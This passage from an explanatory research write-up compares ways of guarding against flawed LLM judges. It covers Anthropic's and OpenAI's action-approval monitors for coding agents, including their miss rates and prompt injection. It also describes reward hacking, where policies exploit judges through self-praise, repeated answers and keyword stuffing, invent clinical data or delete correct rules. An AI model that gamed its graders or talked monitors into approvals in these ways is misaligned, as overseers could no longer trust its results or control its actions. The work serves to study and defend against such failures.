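Anthropic also tested other designs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool output made the judge worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's instructions. It missed the fewest of these when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The judge's quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real overstepping actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overstepping actions missed to 17%. In most of the remaining misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly classified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it read a request to tidy up a pull request as approval to overwrite its history.

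A separate conversation can also make an unauthorised task look authorised. When one Claude Code agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instructions appear in the second agent's conversation as the user's message. Anthropic therefore has the judge check the task before the handover, while the judge still has access to the real user's request.

OpenAI's reviewer can see where a job number came from, but it also reads text that could mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 90.3% of synthetic overstepping actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving untrusted code, stolen secrets or outside uploads. The prompt-injection figure was 90.2% when the test included other kinds of harm. Human and automated attackers still found ways to get its approval. The companies used different tests, so these figures can't show which company's design is better.

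The reviewer also receives only requests to leave the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex normally works, so it cannot stop harm done inside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven.

Both judges give the agent a reason when they refuse an action. The reason helps the agent find a safer method, but it could also help the agent learn how to win approval. Codex stops after repeated refusals, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also applies the user's fixed rules for blocking an action or asking permission before it consults the judge, so no argument can change them.

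### Separate weights

A frozen copy of the model can't become more lenient during training, but the policy can still learn to exploit the copy's existing weaknesses.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, compared frozen and changing judges on grade-school mathematics. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote a solution, and a judge read the problem and the solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave "Yes". When the current policy was also the judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with known answers. Training with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge worked about as well.

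When Rentschler and Roberts continued the self-judging run well past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to state that its answer was the only logical conclusion, or to repeat the final answer many times. They think these outputs exploited the judge's tendency to agree. With frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 judges, accuracy also peaked and then began to fall, so a judge can fail this way without its weights changing. Adding three frozen models to the self-judge to form a panel didn't prevent the collapse.

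The medical-image results in *Verification Mirage* suggest that a different model may catch mistakes that the actor would repeat as a judge. But the developer then has to run a second model, which may be a weaker judge.

### Separate rewards

Developers can also limit how much a verdict affects the reward. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a favourable case in *StraTA*, where they trained Qwen2.5 models on tasks that included simulated household chores and online shopping. The agent wrote a strategy, tried to carry it out, and then reviewed its own steps, flagging any that neither followed the strategy nor helped with the task.

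A rule-based program gave a reward of up to 1 for success and 0 for failure, with 0.1 deducted for each flagged step. Like the decoupled self-grades that Africa and Ting tested, the review earned no reward, so training couldn't directly reinforce lenient reviews.

The accuracy of the reviews, measured against GPT-5.5's judgments of the same steps, rose from 72.6% before training to 90.1% after 50 of the 150 training steps. Part of the rise came from the agent behaving better, which left fewer faults to miss. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 found fault with about 62% of the agent's steps at the start and 31% later. The same figures imply that the reviews also became better at telling faulty steps from sound ones, with discrimination rising from about 0.44 to 0.80. Both calculations treat GPT-5.5's judgments as correct.

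The benefit depended on the weight of the penalty. The table shows success rates for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Penalty for a flagged step | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No self-review | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| 0.01 | 84.5% | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| 1 | 87.1% | 61.8% |

At the largest weight, self-review was no better than leaving it out.

Even a small penalty can have a large influence in some groups of attempts. Like GRPO, StraTA divides differences in reward by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts under one strategy fail, each gets an outcome reward of 0. Apart from penalties for length and format, only the agent's flags then make the rewards for steps differ, and the division magnifies those small differences. The self-review therefore has the most influence when the outcome rewards are all the same. Xue and colleagues also looked for signs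 that the agent was only pretending to follow its strategy. GPT-5.5 examined 200 attempts at each of the two kinds of task and marked 1.5% of the household attempts and 3.0% of the shopping attempts as suspected deception, but confirmed none.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* used a language-model judge to score each predicted output of the software environment on five qualities. For some of the data, a program also checked whether the prediction was correct, and the developers weighted the judge's score against this check 9 to 1. The policy added self-praising statements that an operation had succeeded and that every field was correct, and it repeated key terms from the judge prompt.

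The developers applied three remedies together:

- Software extracts only the marked prediction, so the judge never sees the policy's reasoning. This removes self-praise from the reasoning but not from the prediction.
- The judge prompt sorts the content by type and requires an exact match for anything with only one correct value. Self-praise in those parts earns no credit.
- The program's share of the reward depends on correctness alone, so self-praise can't raise it.

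The program's share may be too small to stop self-praise by itself. Both signals have a maximum of 25 points. If the ratio applies to each prediction, the policy loses at most 2.5 points by failing the program's check. Praise that raised all five of the judge's scores from 3 to 4 would add 4.5 points, which would more than offset the loss. The exact-match rule is meant to prevent such a gain.

### A separate source of truth

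Exact matching requires a correct answer from outside the model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that when a judge instead decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, training barely progressed, mainly because the judge rejected too many good predictions.

Rentschler and Roberts tested how many correct answers a self-judging model needs. They added the correct answer to the judge prompt for a fraction of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable in the long run when 10% of the problems had answers, and slipped slightly but didn't collapse when only 1% did. Each training update used 96 prompts, so 1% is about one prompt per update.

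The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. If a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%, the reward rises by about 0.10. If the judge sees the correct answer and gives "Yes" a 0.1% probability instead of 99% for a wrong solution, the reward falls by about 6.9, roughly 70 times as much. A method that gives only rewards of 0 or 1 might need more known answers.

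The judge must also use the answer it receives. In Zhao and colleagues' failed training run, the judge did not, and it accepted empty solutions. Using a program to compare the answers, where possible, avoids this weakness.

A judge can add information that an answer check lacks, because a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the policy's prompt during training, then replaced it with a random one in the test. Policies rewarded for correct final answers had learned to justify whatever answer they received. Another policy was trained with a judge that assessed whether the solution followed logically from the question, even if the answer was wrong. That policy solved over 80% of the test problems despite the random answers in its prompt.

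### Checks that overrule the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a September 2026 paper on agents that improve their own prompts, proposes letting fixed checks overrule the judge. When the optimiser filled explanations with keywords that the judge scored highly, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

Improving the judge prompt had limited success. One prompt agreed with the existing scores on 80% of its tuning set but only 51.9% of all directories. Engineers had scored only the 15 directories used for tuning. A model tuned to imitate them had scored the other 39, and the published figures imply that the judge matched that model's scores on about 41% of those. The prompt clearly worked less well outside the tuning set, but its agreement with people there is unknown.

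The proposed system uses separate model calls to diagnose a failure, draft a change to the prompt and review the draft. None of these calls can apply the change. Before the review, fixed checks limit the number of edits and examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format still works. If a check fails, the reviewer can't approve the change. If the reviewer approves the change, the system applies it, reruns the tests and reverses it if the pass rate falls.

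In about 50 rounds, the system blocked or reversed 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of them, but these six then lowered the test results, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests also used far more tokens than any other check. In one run with 100 test cases, the tests used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000.

These checks are only as independent as the scores they use. A rule that keeps any change with a higher pass rate would have kept the keyword-filled explanations, because the judge determined that pass rate. Extra test cases scored by the same judge would probably have shown the same gain.

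The reference answers can also be wrong. A data-processing error caused some contracts that lacked required tax clauses to be labelled compliant. The optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the agent's prompt to match the labels. To detect agents that read the answer file, the paper recommends adding a test case that no honest agent could pass and investigating any perfect score.

### Choosing which outputs to label

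Correct labels from experts are expensive, so it matters which outputs they label. A random sample of ordinary outputs may contain few of the mistakes that training will later make common.

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question and gives the wrong one 3% of the time. The judge scores the wrong answer 0.75 points higher than the right one. A standard simplified model of training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here β measures how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. With β = 4, the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability rises from 3% to about 38%. Only about one in 33 samples from the original model would have revealed the problem.

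Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose envelope sampling to find such outputs before training. Their method assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's score, and considers every reward in that range. For each output x, it calculates

envelope(x) = the highest probability of x after training on any of these rewards.

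The developer then samples outputs for labelling in proportion to this value. In practice, the developer can start with samples from a model already optimised against the judge, then keep the rarer outputs more often. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge before the final training run.

In one test, Qwen3.8-27B was both actor and judge. The actor answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge prompt rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the judge raised the actor's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels, the error rate was still 33.5% with ordinary sampling but 2.1% with envelope sampling.

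The number of samples per question explains most of the difference. Each of the 58 questions came up about 4.4 times. Ordinary sampling picked the wrong answer about 3% of the time, so it would never have picked the wrong answer on roughly 87% of the questions. Envelope sampling picked the wrong answer about half the time, so it would have missed it on only about 5% of the questions.

This experiment tests the choice of labels, not the effect of shared weights. The researchers deliberately wrote the flaw into the judge prompt and used the formula to calculate the effect of training, without changing any weights. They note that developers usually can't verify the assumption about how close the judge is to the true reward.

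Dandapanthula and colleagues also ran a test with real training, in which Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes and Qwen3-8B judged how complete they were. The judge gave credit for vital signs even when Qwen3-4B had invented them. Another model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. When those notes came from ordinary sampling, 19.8% of the notes Qwen3-4B wrote after training had at least three invented vital signs. With envelope sampling, the figure was 1.0%, compared with 1.6% before training. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the reference labels in place of physicians.

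Labelling outputs from the judge-optimised model without the extra reweighting worked about as well as envelope sampling on the clinical notes. In a shorter training run, it left one seriously fabricated note out of 192, compared with four for envelope sampling and 29 for ordinary sampling. It did somewhat worse than envelope sampling in the trivia test, with an error of 4.8% after 256 labels. Most of the benefit may therefore come from labelling the kinds of outputs that optimising against the judge produces.

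### Arrangements and their costs

| Arrangement | Failure it reduces | Failure it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Leniency towards the model's own turn | Blind spots in the shared weights | Another model call |
| Withholding the agent's prose and tool output | Persuasion and injected instructions aimed at the judge | Mistakes about what the user authorised | The judge can't trace where details came from |
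| Frozen copy as judge | A judge that becomes more lenient in training | Weaknesses already in the copy | Storing and running a second set of weights |
| Different model as judge | Some errors the actor would repeat | Weaknesses that models share | Running a second model, which may judge less well |
| Small self-review penalty, with no reward for the review | Direct reward for lenient verdicts | Strong influence when all outcomes are equal | An outcome check for every task |
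| Extracting only the answer | Self-praise in the reasoning | Self-praise inside the answer | A strict output format |
| Correct answers for some training problems | Late collapse from self-judging | Cases where the judge ignores the answer | Labels, for 1% to 10% of problems in the one test |
| Fixed checks that overrule the judge | Listed faults and measured drops in performance | Unlisted faults, wrong labels and scores from a flawed judge | Little for simple checks, much more for repeated testing |
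| Envelope sampling | Rare bad outputs that the judge overrates | Errors outside the assumed range | Expert labels and a trial optimisation against the judge |
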